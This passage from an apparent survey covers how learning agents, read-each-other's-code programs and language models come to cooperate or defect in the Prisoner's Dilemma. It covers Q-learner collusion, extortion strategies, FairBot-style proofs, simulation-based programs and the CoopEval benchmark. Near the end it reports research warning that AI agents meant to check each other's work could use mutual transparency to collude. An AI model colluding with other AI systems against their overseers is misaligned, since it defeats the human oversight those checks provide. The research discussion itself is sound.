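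These players don't need to model each other, but their fixed aspiration makes them easy to exploit. Against a permanent defector, such a player is never satisfied and keeps alternating between payoffs of 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. A haggling agent would eventually fall back on the hypothesis that anything can happen, and get 1. Crandall and Goodrich studied an aspiration-based algorithm that also avoids such exploitation. They showed that, with suitable settings, it probably comes close to Pareto-efficient outcomes against itself in most non-zero-sum games. Haggling agents differ mainly in that they have explicit hypotheses about how the other player responds, so they can plan several moves ahead.

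### How weak the general guarantees are

Proposition 1 covers only hypotheses without probabilities. For hypotheses with probabilities, the best-understood case is the *robust bandit*. In each round the agent picks an act, an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that act, and the agent sees the outcome. Let V be the highest average payoff that the agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis. The agent's regret after T rounds is

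T · V − its expected total payoff.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave an algorithm whose regret, for a broad class of hypotheses, grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends such bounds to more general problems, including some in which an act affects later rounds. It does not show that an agent could compute what to do in a reasonable time.

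Computation is a serious obstacle. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one class of problems in which payoffs and constraints are linear. Several slight extensions of that class are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. In one example, learning is hard even though an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily find its best act. With only two acts, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an existing algorithm is fast enough. But in a bandit problem, every round is alike, so an opponent that retaliates doesn't fit the model. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the grain of truth problem open.

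Low regret also guarantees little when the other player is kinder than the worst case. Suppose each of an agent's hypotheses gives only a fixed range for the probability that the other player cooperates in any round. The agent cooperates as long as the other player's moves have strictly alternated between cooperation and defection from the start, and otherwise defects. Against a player who alternates forever, it gets 2 and 0 in turn, an average of 1, although it could average 2 by always defecting.

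This foolish policy has low regret under every one of the agent's hypotheses. If the range excludes 0 or 1, a long run of strict alternation is extremely unlikely. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the guaranteed value is only 1, which the policy achieves. The regret bound therefore doesn't rule out this policy, though a sensible algorithm would not follow it.

A richer list of hypotheses helps. For example, under the hypothesis that the other player cooperates in every odd-numbered round, the agent can guarantee itself an average of 2, so the foolish policy would have high regret. Partial hypotheses can cover more players than complete ones. If the other player follows an intricate pattern that always includes cooperation in every third round, a hypothesis about those rounds alone is enough to guarantee an average of 5/3. But nobody has shown which list would be rich enough to cover the players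 an agent is likely to meet and still small enough for the agent to use.

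## Learning from reward alone

The learners in the last two sections have hypotheses about the other player. A simpler learner only keeps an estimate of each act's payoff. It usually chooses the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. It has no built-in decision theory, but it may still come to act like a CDT or an EDT agent. Which one it resembles depends largely on whether the other player's moves change along with the learner's experiments.

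### Q-learning without memory

*Q-learning* is the standard example. The learner stores a number Q(s, a) for each act a in each situation s. This is its estimate of the total payoff from doing a now and choosing well afterwards. Suppose it does a in s, gets the payoff r and ends up in situation s′. It then changes its estimate to

Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the new situation and δ is the discount factor. The bracket is the difference between what the learner just experienced and what it expected, and the step size α sets how much of this difference the learner corrects at once. An *ε-greedy* learner picks the act with the highest estimate, but tries another with a small probability ε.

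A memoryless learner treats every round as the same situation. The future term is then the same for both acts, so the example below sets δ to 0. Two learners with a step size of 1/2 each start with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. Both would cooperate, but in the first round one of them happens to try defecting.

| Round | Moves | Payoffs | First learner's new estimates (cooperate, defect) | Second learner's new estimates (cooperate, defect) |
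|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 2, 2.25 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2, 1.63 | 1, 1.25 |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 1, 1.63 | 1, 2.13 |
| 4 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1.31 | 1, 1.56 |

From here on both defect, and their estimates for defecting fall towards 1 but never below it. If one now tries cooperating, it gets 0 and its estimate for cooperating drops to 0.5. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes this trap, in which occasional experiments against a player who mostly defects confirm that defection is best. The learners can escape if both happen to try cooperation in the same round, but in the paper's simulations joint cooperation didn't last long.

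Memoryless learners sometimes do better than this. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), they cooperated much of the time if mutual cooperation was attractive enough, though cooperation repeatedly broke down and restarted. They can't have been retaliating, because they had no memory of earlier moves. Later simulations suggest that such cooperation may eventually disappear, only slowly. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), learners with a very small step size eventually settled on mutual defection even when the payoff from defecting on a cooperator was only 7 per cent higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

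### One round of memory

A learner that remembers the previous round can learn that defecting now leads to a worse situation in the next round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied such learners in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Three policies can sustain themselves when both players use them: always defect, grim trigger, and *Pavlov*, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects.

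Suppose one of two Pavlov players defects once. Both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate again. The punishment lasts only one round, so it deters defection only if

δ > (gain from defecting on a cooperator) / (loss from one round of mutual defection).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting and the loss that follows are both 1, so Pavlov never deters defection. If mutual cooperation pays 2.5 instead of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 1.5, so Pavlov deters defection for any δ above 1/3.

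Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to Pavlov in *self-play*, where both players use the same table of estimates. The simplest version of the proof has no experiments. The players have just defected, and their table recommends defection in every situation. With payoffs of 3, 2.5, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.6, the proof requires these starting estimates:

- between 2.5 and 3.91 for cooperating after mutual defection;
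- between 3.91 and 6.25 for cooperating after mutual cooperation, and higher than the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

At first both players defect, and their estimate of the value of defecting falls towards 2.5, the value of permanent mutual defection. When it drops below their estimate for cooperating, they both cooperate. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls towards 3.91, its value while they alternate. Once it drops below their estimate for cooperating again, they keep cooperating, and their estimate for doing so rises towards 6.25, the value of permanent cooperation.

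The players therefore reach cooperation only if they start out optimistic about acts they haven't tried. In the simulations, learners whose starting estimates broke any of the conditions did not end up with Pavlov.

A second theorem covers players who experiment. If ε and α are small enough, the players very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Too much experimenting prevents this, and none of the simulated pairs learned to cooperate when ε was 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues also saw learners move from defection to Pavlov when they replaced the table with a neural network.

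In self-play, both players use the same table, so they always make the same move unless one of them experiments. They therefore mostly observe mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which makes cooperation look better to them for the same reason that it does to an EDT agent facing its copy. This effect doesn't depend on retaliation. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperated most of the time but kept switching between policies.

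### When payoffs depend on the policy

Trying an act occasionally doesn't show a learner what will happen if it always acts that way. For example, a self-driving car might decide at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, with other drivers unable to tell which it has chosen. It may find that careful driving works better. But if it then drives carefully every day, other drivers will learn this and cut in front of it.

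This example comes from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), who studied problems where the payoff depends on the act and also on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. A Prisoner's Dilemma is such a problem if the other player uses the learner's own policy but makes its own random draws. If the policy cooperates with probability x, then

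- cooperating is worth 2x;
- defecting is worth 1 + 2x;
- the policy as a whole is worth x · 2x + (1 − x)(1 + 2x), which is 1 + x.

The best policy is to always cooperate. But whatever x is, the learner finds that defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so it defects more often and its average payoff falls from 2 towards 1.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it chooses is the best one, given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that if a value-based learner keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise the learner would eventually find a better act and switch. In the dilemma above, only permanent defection is ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box always holds 5, and the other box holds 10 if the predictor expects the learner to leave the visible one, and nothing otherwise.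 The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which yields 5, although a policy of leaving the visible box yields 10.

A learner in these problems acts like a CDT agent because its experiments are independent of what the other player does. The result changes if they aren't. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, which makes it an ordinary reward-learning problem. In the dilemma, if the other player's move matches the learner's with probability p even when the learner is experimenting, the learner's average payoffs approach the values an EDT agent would calculate. It therefore learns to cooperate if p is above the EDT threshold of 3/4.

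A learner can also keep cooperating because it has stopped experimenting and never finds out what reward defection would bring. It can also learn to cooperate by trying out whole policies instead of individual acts. If it plays against a player who shares its policy, and always cooperates for one long period and always defects for another, its reward averages 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind end up with the policy that EDT favours. Aryal and colleagues built their infra-Bayesian agent, which takes one box in Newcomb's problem, partly in response to the failures that Bell and colleagues found.

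Some learners never settle. In the problem where Death predicts which city the agent will be in, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but an ε-greedy learner always favours one city. Once it favours Damascus, Death goes there and Aleppo starts to look better, so the learner switches, and the same thing then happens with Aleppo. Learners whose choice probabilities change smoothly with their estimates often settle if they reduce their randomness slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where even these learners cannot settle. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't cause this difficulty, because a learner can settle on defection.

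What an agent learns also depends on where its reward comes from. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose reward is an overseer's calculation of the expected value of its action. The agent's behavior then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, an overseer who uses CDT would score defection against a copy of the agent one point higher than cooperation. An agent trained on those scores could learn to defect even if the copy always made the same move when the agent experimented.

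### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for learners that doesn't ask what an untaken act would have paid. In each round, the agent chooses an act and estimates its payoff. It also has a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended act and a promised payoff for every round. The agent meets the standard if

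- its estimates are no higher than its actual payoffs, on average in the long run;
- whenever a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and the payoffs in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The agent may therefore disregard a high promise only if it has good evidence that the promise is false. One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the payoff it promises, up to that budget. The agent follows the highest bidder, then subtracts the promise from that hypothesis's budget and adds the payoff actually received. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances, so that a run of bad luck doesn't exclude it permanently.

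Suppose two exact copies of such an agent play each other and always see the same things. Their moves match even when they are testing a hypothesis. Whenever they test the hypothesis "cooperate and get 2", they therefore both cooperate and get 2, so each agent must eventually average at least 2. The copies can do this only by cooperating in almost every round. Agents that meet the standard also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer say that such agents generally choose as EDT recommends in cases like these.

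Two agents that are not copies can also cooperate, but they need not. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players an average payoff above 1, some pair of agents meets the standard and comes arbitrarily close to that mixture. This resembles the folk theorem but does not rely on retaliation, because each agent tries to maximize only its payoff in the current round.

The outcome depends instead on when the agents run their tests. If both test defection in the same rounds, each test yields a reward of 1, and a hypothesis that predicted 3 for defecting fails. If one tests defection while the other cooperates, the test yields 3 and the prediction holds. The standard does not specify the timing, so similar learners may settle on either cooperation or defection. By contrast, learners that minimize regret in the usual sense always end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The standard guarantees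 good results only in the long run and does not specify how long a pair of agents might take to reach cooperation.

### Influencing what the other player learns

Most of these learners treat the other player as part of their environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only if the other player's policy is fixed. If both players are learning, each keeps changing the problem the other is solving. A *learning-aware* agent considers how its own moves will affect what the other player learns.

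Suppose the other player gradually adopts whatever gives it the highest average payoff. The agent could always defect after the other player defects, and cooperate four times out of five after it cooperates. If the other player cooperates in a share x of the rounds, its average payoff is 1 + 0.6x and the agent's is 1 + 1.2x. The other player does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.6 and the agent 2.2. Such a policy, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, is called *extortion*.

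If two agents use this policy against each other, their cooperation soon dies out and both get 1. But either could get 1.6 by always cooperating, so if both are still learning, each has a reason to cooperate more. This holds as long as each returns the other's cooperation more than half the time. Two agents that set out to exploit each other can therefore teach each other to cooperate.

Researchers have used two main methods to train learning-aware agents. In the first, the agent calculates how its moves will change the other player's next update. It has to assume a particular learning rule for the other player, and this assumption is wrong if the other player is also learning-aware. In the second, the agent treats a long series of games, including all the updates between them, as a single game. This method requires strictly dividing players into fast and slow learners.

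### Training against a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without either method. Their agents used *in-context learning*, in which a neural network adapts to what it has seen so far without changing its weights. Such an agent adjusts to its opponent quickly within a game, while training changes its weights slowly across many games. Its fast learning can therefore let other agents exploit it, while its slow learning can let it exploit them.

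The agents were small networks that played games of 100 rounds, with each payoff 1 lower than those used here. Every agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with fixed random policies. Each of these policies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

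Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. The first, a standard method, makes an act more likely if it turned out better than expected. The second, *predictive policy improvement*, is a practical approximation of the self-predicting Bayesian agents described earlier. A network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the act that does better. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games and repeat the process.

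With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in experiments that the researchers repeated with ten random starting points. They then removed one part of the set-up at a time:

- When the agents played only other learning agents, they ended up defecting.
- When the agents played the mixed pool but learned at the start of each game whom they were facing, they also ended up defecting.

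The second result is more surprising because better information made the agents do worse. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't have to learn to adapt during the game. If it doesn't adapt, other agents can't influence it by rewarding its cooperation, and nothing leads the pair away from mutual defection.

They tested this explanation in stages, using predictive policy improvement. They first trained an agent only against the simple opponents, and it learned to identify each one and find a best reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate on terms that gave the new agent the larger share of the payoffs. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then from one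 game to the next as training reinforced the change.

The standard training method gave less stable results in the final stage. Its extorting agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on their random starting point. Agents trained in the mixed pool from the beginning avoided this collapse. Early in training, they tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more as it went on, which fits the proposed explanation.

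The fixed length of 100 rounds leaves room for backward induction. Weis and colleagues chose it to approximate an endless game and say that it is long enough for networks this small. A more capable agent might learn to defect near the end, and the others might then learn to defect earlier. The result may therefore depend on the agents' limits, just as cooperation between simple machines depends on their inability to count the rounds.

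Weis and colleagues also analysed which equilibria predictive policy improvement can reach. They define a *predictive equilibrium* as one in which each agent's network predicts the games resulting from the agents' policies as well as it can. If the predictions are perfect, this is a subjective embedded equilibrium, which can involve either cooperation or defection. The theory therefore doesn't explain why these agents cooperated, and the evidence for mutual extortion as the explanation comes from the experiments. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt in context and train on very varied behaviour, but the experiments used only small networks playing a single two-player game.

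## Commitment and reading the other player's program

The agents in the last section came to cooperate by influencing what the other player learned during the game. A player can also influence the other before the game starts, by committing to how it will act. A CDT agent that would defect at the moment of choice may want to do this, because the other player may act differently if it can see the commitment.

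### Promises with and without conditions

An unconditional commitment to cooperate gives the other player no reason to cooperate. If a player lets a machine that always cooperates move for it, and shows the other player the machine, the other player can get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so it defects. The player with the machine gets 0, when it could have had 1 by defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of one-sided commitment, along with non-binding talk, among the arrangements that leave defection dominant.

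A conditional promise can give the other player a reason to cooperate. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give the example of a divorcing couple who can each act in person or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and otherwise defects. The couple's original game has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the option to hire a lawyer turns it into a larger game whose moves are commitments.

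| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperate in person | Defect in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate in person** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other move, and it is better than all of them if the other side does the same. A CDT agent therefore hires one if it sees any chance that the other side will too, even if it expects no further rounds and doesn't think the other player is like itself. Its choice of lawyer affects what the other side's lawyer does, whereas its act in the original game had no effect on the other player's act. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the larger game, but a player who switches from defecting to hiring a flexible lawyer loses nothing.

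Conditional promises can be circular. Two shops cannot both keep a promise to undercut the other by $50. If both players promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits. The lawyers avoid this problem because each responds to the type of lawyer on the other side, not to that lawyer's move. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, a suitable set of conditional commitment devices can support every outcome that the folk theorem allows in a repeated game, even though the players meet only once.

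### Agents whose policies others can predict

A binding device is useful to a CDT agent because the agent would otherwise choose differently later. In the earlier game, the players move in turn, and the first cooperates only if it predicts cooperation in return. A CDT agent moving second would answer cooperation with defection, because that gets it 3 instead of 2. The first player foresees this and defects, so both get 1. Before the game, the CDT agent would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for a device that forced it to return cooperation.

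An FDT agent gets the payoff of 2 without any device, because the first player's prediction depends on the agent's policy. The same is true of any other agent that chooses a whole policy in advance and keeps to it.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability r whichever policy the second player has, and that the second player always answers defection with defection. Then

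- a policy of returning cooperation is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r;
- a policy of exploiting it is worth r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r.

Returning cooperation is at least as good as defecting if r is 2/3 or more. A device that the other player can inspect in effect raises r to 1, so even an agent that chooses whole policies can benefit from one if others find the agent hard to predict.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that when programs can read each other's code, a program benefits from cooperating because the other program predicts its move before it has output anything. Critch concludes that CDT is inadequate for describing such programs. This is true of a program that evaluates its move only when it is about to make it, but not of a CDT agent deciding which program to submit, because the code it submits causes the other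 program's response.

### Cooperating only with copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

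This program never cooperates with a defector. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a program *unexploitable*. They explain that its main weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies. If someone adds a comment to one copy or translates it into another programming language, the two versions defect against each other. A population of such programs would split into groups that defect against one another for no good reason. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

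### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues' *FairBot* looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must use the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. They can seem bound to defect, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

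1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates. So if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable. By the first step, both are then true.
3. The first two steps rely only on the programs' code and on simple facts about proofs, so they can be carried out within Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
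4. *Löb's theorem* states that whenever Peano arithmetic proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. So "A and B" is provable.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem implies that a sound theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. This is surprising because one might expect a sound theory to prove this for every statement S. No matching argument leads the two FairBots to defect, because they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

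FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. It can't be exploited as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets a payoff of 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to collect the extra 1. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against an unconditional cooperator. Proving the second condition requires an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot would defect against a permanent defector, PrudentBot must show that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists. An inconsistent theory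 would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

No program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found none, so FairBot as described cannot be implemented. Critch's version searches only for proofs shorter than k characters. If k is very small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. The result covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates. Their length limits can differ, but both must be large and must allow enough extra length when the opponent's program is long.

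### Cooperating after a simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore prefer programs that run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Programs that simulate each other can avoid an endless chain of simulations if each has a small chance of moving without running one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately. The program simulating it copies this move, and so on back to the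 start, so both players always cooperate. At ε = 0.1, each chain is ten programs long on average.

A permanent defector can exploit this program a little, because the program still cooperates with probability ε. On average, the program gets 1 − ε and the defector gets 1 + 2ε. A player who cooperates with the program gets 2, so defecting is no better than cooperating if ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and this limit on ε is the tit-for-tat threshold from the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of δ.

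| Program | Against a reworded version of itself | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with copies | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulates the other program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the last three programs also cooperate with one another. For example, if FairBot cooperates with the simulating program, the simulating program copies it and cooperates too. Löb's theorem then applies much as it does to two FairBots. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program doesn't always defect against a permanent defector. PrudentBot has to accept a proof that the simulating program would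 do so with probability at least 1 − ε. If PrudentBot requires a higher probability, it defects, and gets a payoff of 3 whenever the simulating program cooperates immediately. With this change, players who rely on different methods can cooperate without agreeing on a program beforehand.

Oesterheld's simulating program responds to only one simulated move by the other player, so it can imitate tit-for-tat but not policies that depend on a longer history. Cooper and colleagues' version simulates a series of earlier rounds. If the programs use a shared source of random numbers to coordinate how many rounds they simulate, they can reach almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can do this in every game.

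All of these programs see the other program in full. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that see less. In their model, a program receives only probabilities for which program the other player submitted. If these always identify the right program, the players can read each other fully, and if they are the same whatever the other player submits, the players are in effect back in the original game. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments between these extremes, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues regard this partly as a danger, because AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

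### Watching a joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) replaces the separate simulations with one that both players watch. Suppose a device shows two agents a simulation of themselves playing the dilemma, and they then play it for real. This alone doesn't produce cooperation, because agents that have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do.

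The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they act, the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. To keep the chain finite, the device runs each further simulation only with probability p, say 0.99. Only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

Suppose both agents use grim trigger, which here means cooperating unless they have seen someone defect in a simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p. If it is real, it gains 1 by defecting. If it is simulated, the real agents will see its defection and defect too, which lowers its real payoff from 2 to 1. So defecting doesn't raise its expected payoff if p is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for δ under grim trigger in the repeated game.

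Any pair of policies has the same expected payoffs in the one-shot game with simulation as in a repeated game with continuation probability p. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round of the repeated game and the real choice to the last. The real choice comes after exactly t simulations with probability (1 − p)pᵗ, which is also the weight of round t + 1 in a player's average payoff per round in the repeated game. Cooperation again depends on retaliation, but the retaliation takes place in the same one-shot game that the agents are simulating.

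CDT agents can cooperate because a simulated agent's move affects what the real agents see. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with superrationality, which works only for agents that treat a non-causal connection as a reason to act.

The problems of repeated games also arise here. An agent could use grim trigger to demand that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. If the agents know the largest number of simulations the device can run, they can reason backwards from that number and defect throughout.

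The arrangement also requires simulations that the agents can't distinguish from reality. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which this is easy. Two donors each submit a program to a trusted third party, who runs the simulations and then donates the amounts that the real programs choose. Each program receives only a list of numbers, which doesn't reveal whether the run is a simulation. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

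### Competing demands

Like the folk theorem, program equilibrium allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a program that always defects is a best reply to another program that always defects. Unequal payoffs are possible too. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with probability 0.6 if the other program is certain to cooperate, and otherwise defects. The other player can get 1.2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the first player gets 2.4. The first player could get almost 2.5 by cooperating only slightly more than half the time.

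In Tennenholtz's model the players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can choose a program in response to the other's. If they can choose when to commit, each would like to go first and demand that the other accept its terms. But if both commit to this demand before seeing the other's program, neither program is certain to cooperate, so both defect and each player gets 1. A player who could have had 2 from a fair program is better off making the demand only if the other gives in with a probability of at least 5/7.

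The ability to read programs makes the race worse, because a player who reads an unchangeable demand does best to accept it. A player who has already submitted FairBot is safe. FairBot can't prove that the demanding program will cooperate, so it defects, and the player who made the demand earns only 1. An agent that chooses whole policies can protect itself in the same way with a policy of refusing unequal splits, if others predict this before they commit. But this policy doesn't deter a player who commits without first considering how the other will react, and refusing that player's demand then lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.2. Both players may therefore have a reason to commit before they know much about each other.

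### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether language models use such opportunities. It also includes the repetition tests mentioned earlier. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximize its own points, and played with every other model and with itself. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting a business partner with money, and a game in which two sellers can undercut each other's prices.

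Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a continuation probability of 0.8, and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In a fuller version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation*: players can let a mediator move for them, and its moves depend on who else has done so.
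- *Contracts*: players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

A good mediator works like the flexible lawyer, cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for a player who delegates alone. A contract can go further and make cooperation dominant. Suppose it requires each player to pay the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector. The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment don't bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

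The table gives average scores over all four games and average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Scores range from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. The "after selection" columns show results from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually made up a larger share of the population.

| Mechanism | All games | All games, after selection | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma, after selection |
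|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – | 1.41 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – | 1.36 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, although repetition did nearly as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Selection made cooperation almost complete under repetition, mediation and contracts, but reduced the already low level of cooperation without a mechanism. Cooperation under these mechanisms therefore doesn't depend on the models being generous or confused. The models' written reasoning also referred mostly to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play.

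Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each mechanism. The differences in the table therefore reflect which equilibrium the models found and how well they handled each mechanism. GPT-4o, for example, averaged only 1.31 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with mediation because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes recognized that delegating was the dominant move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

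With reputation, models surprisingly cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation also worked better when the continuation probability was lower, even though players then had less to lose from a bad record. Under repetition, changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference, which is less surprising because the whole range is above the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2.

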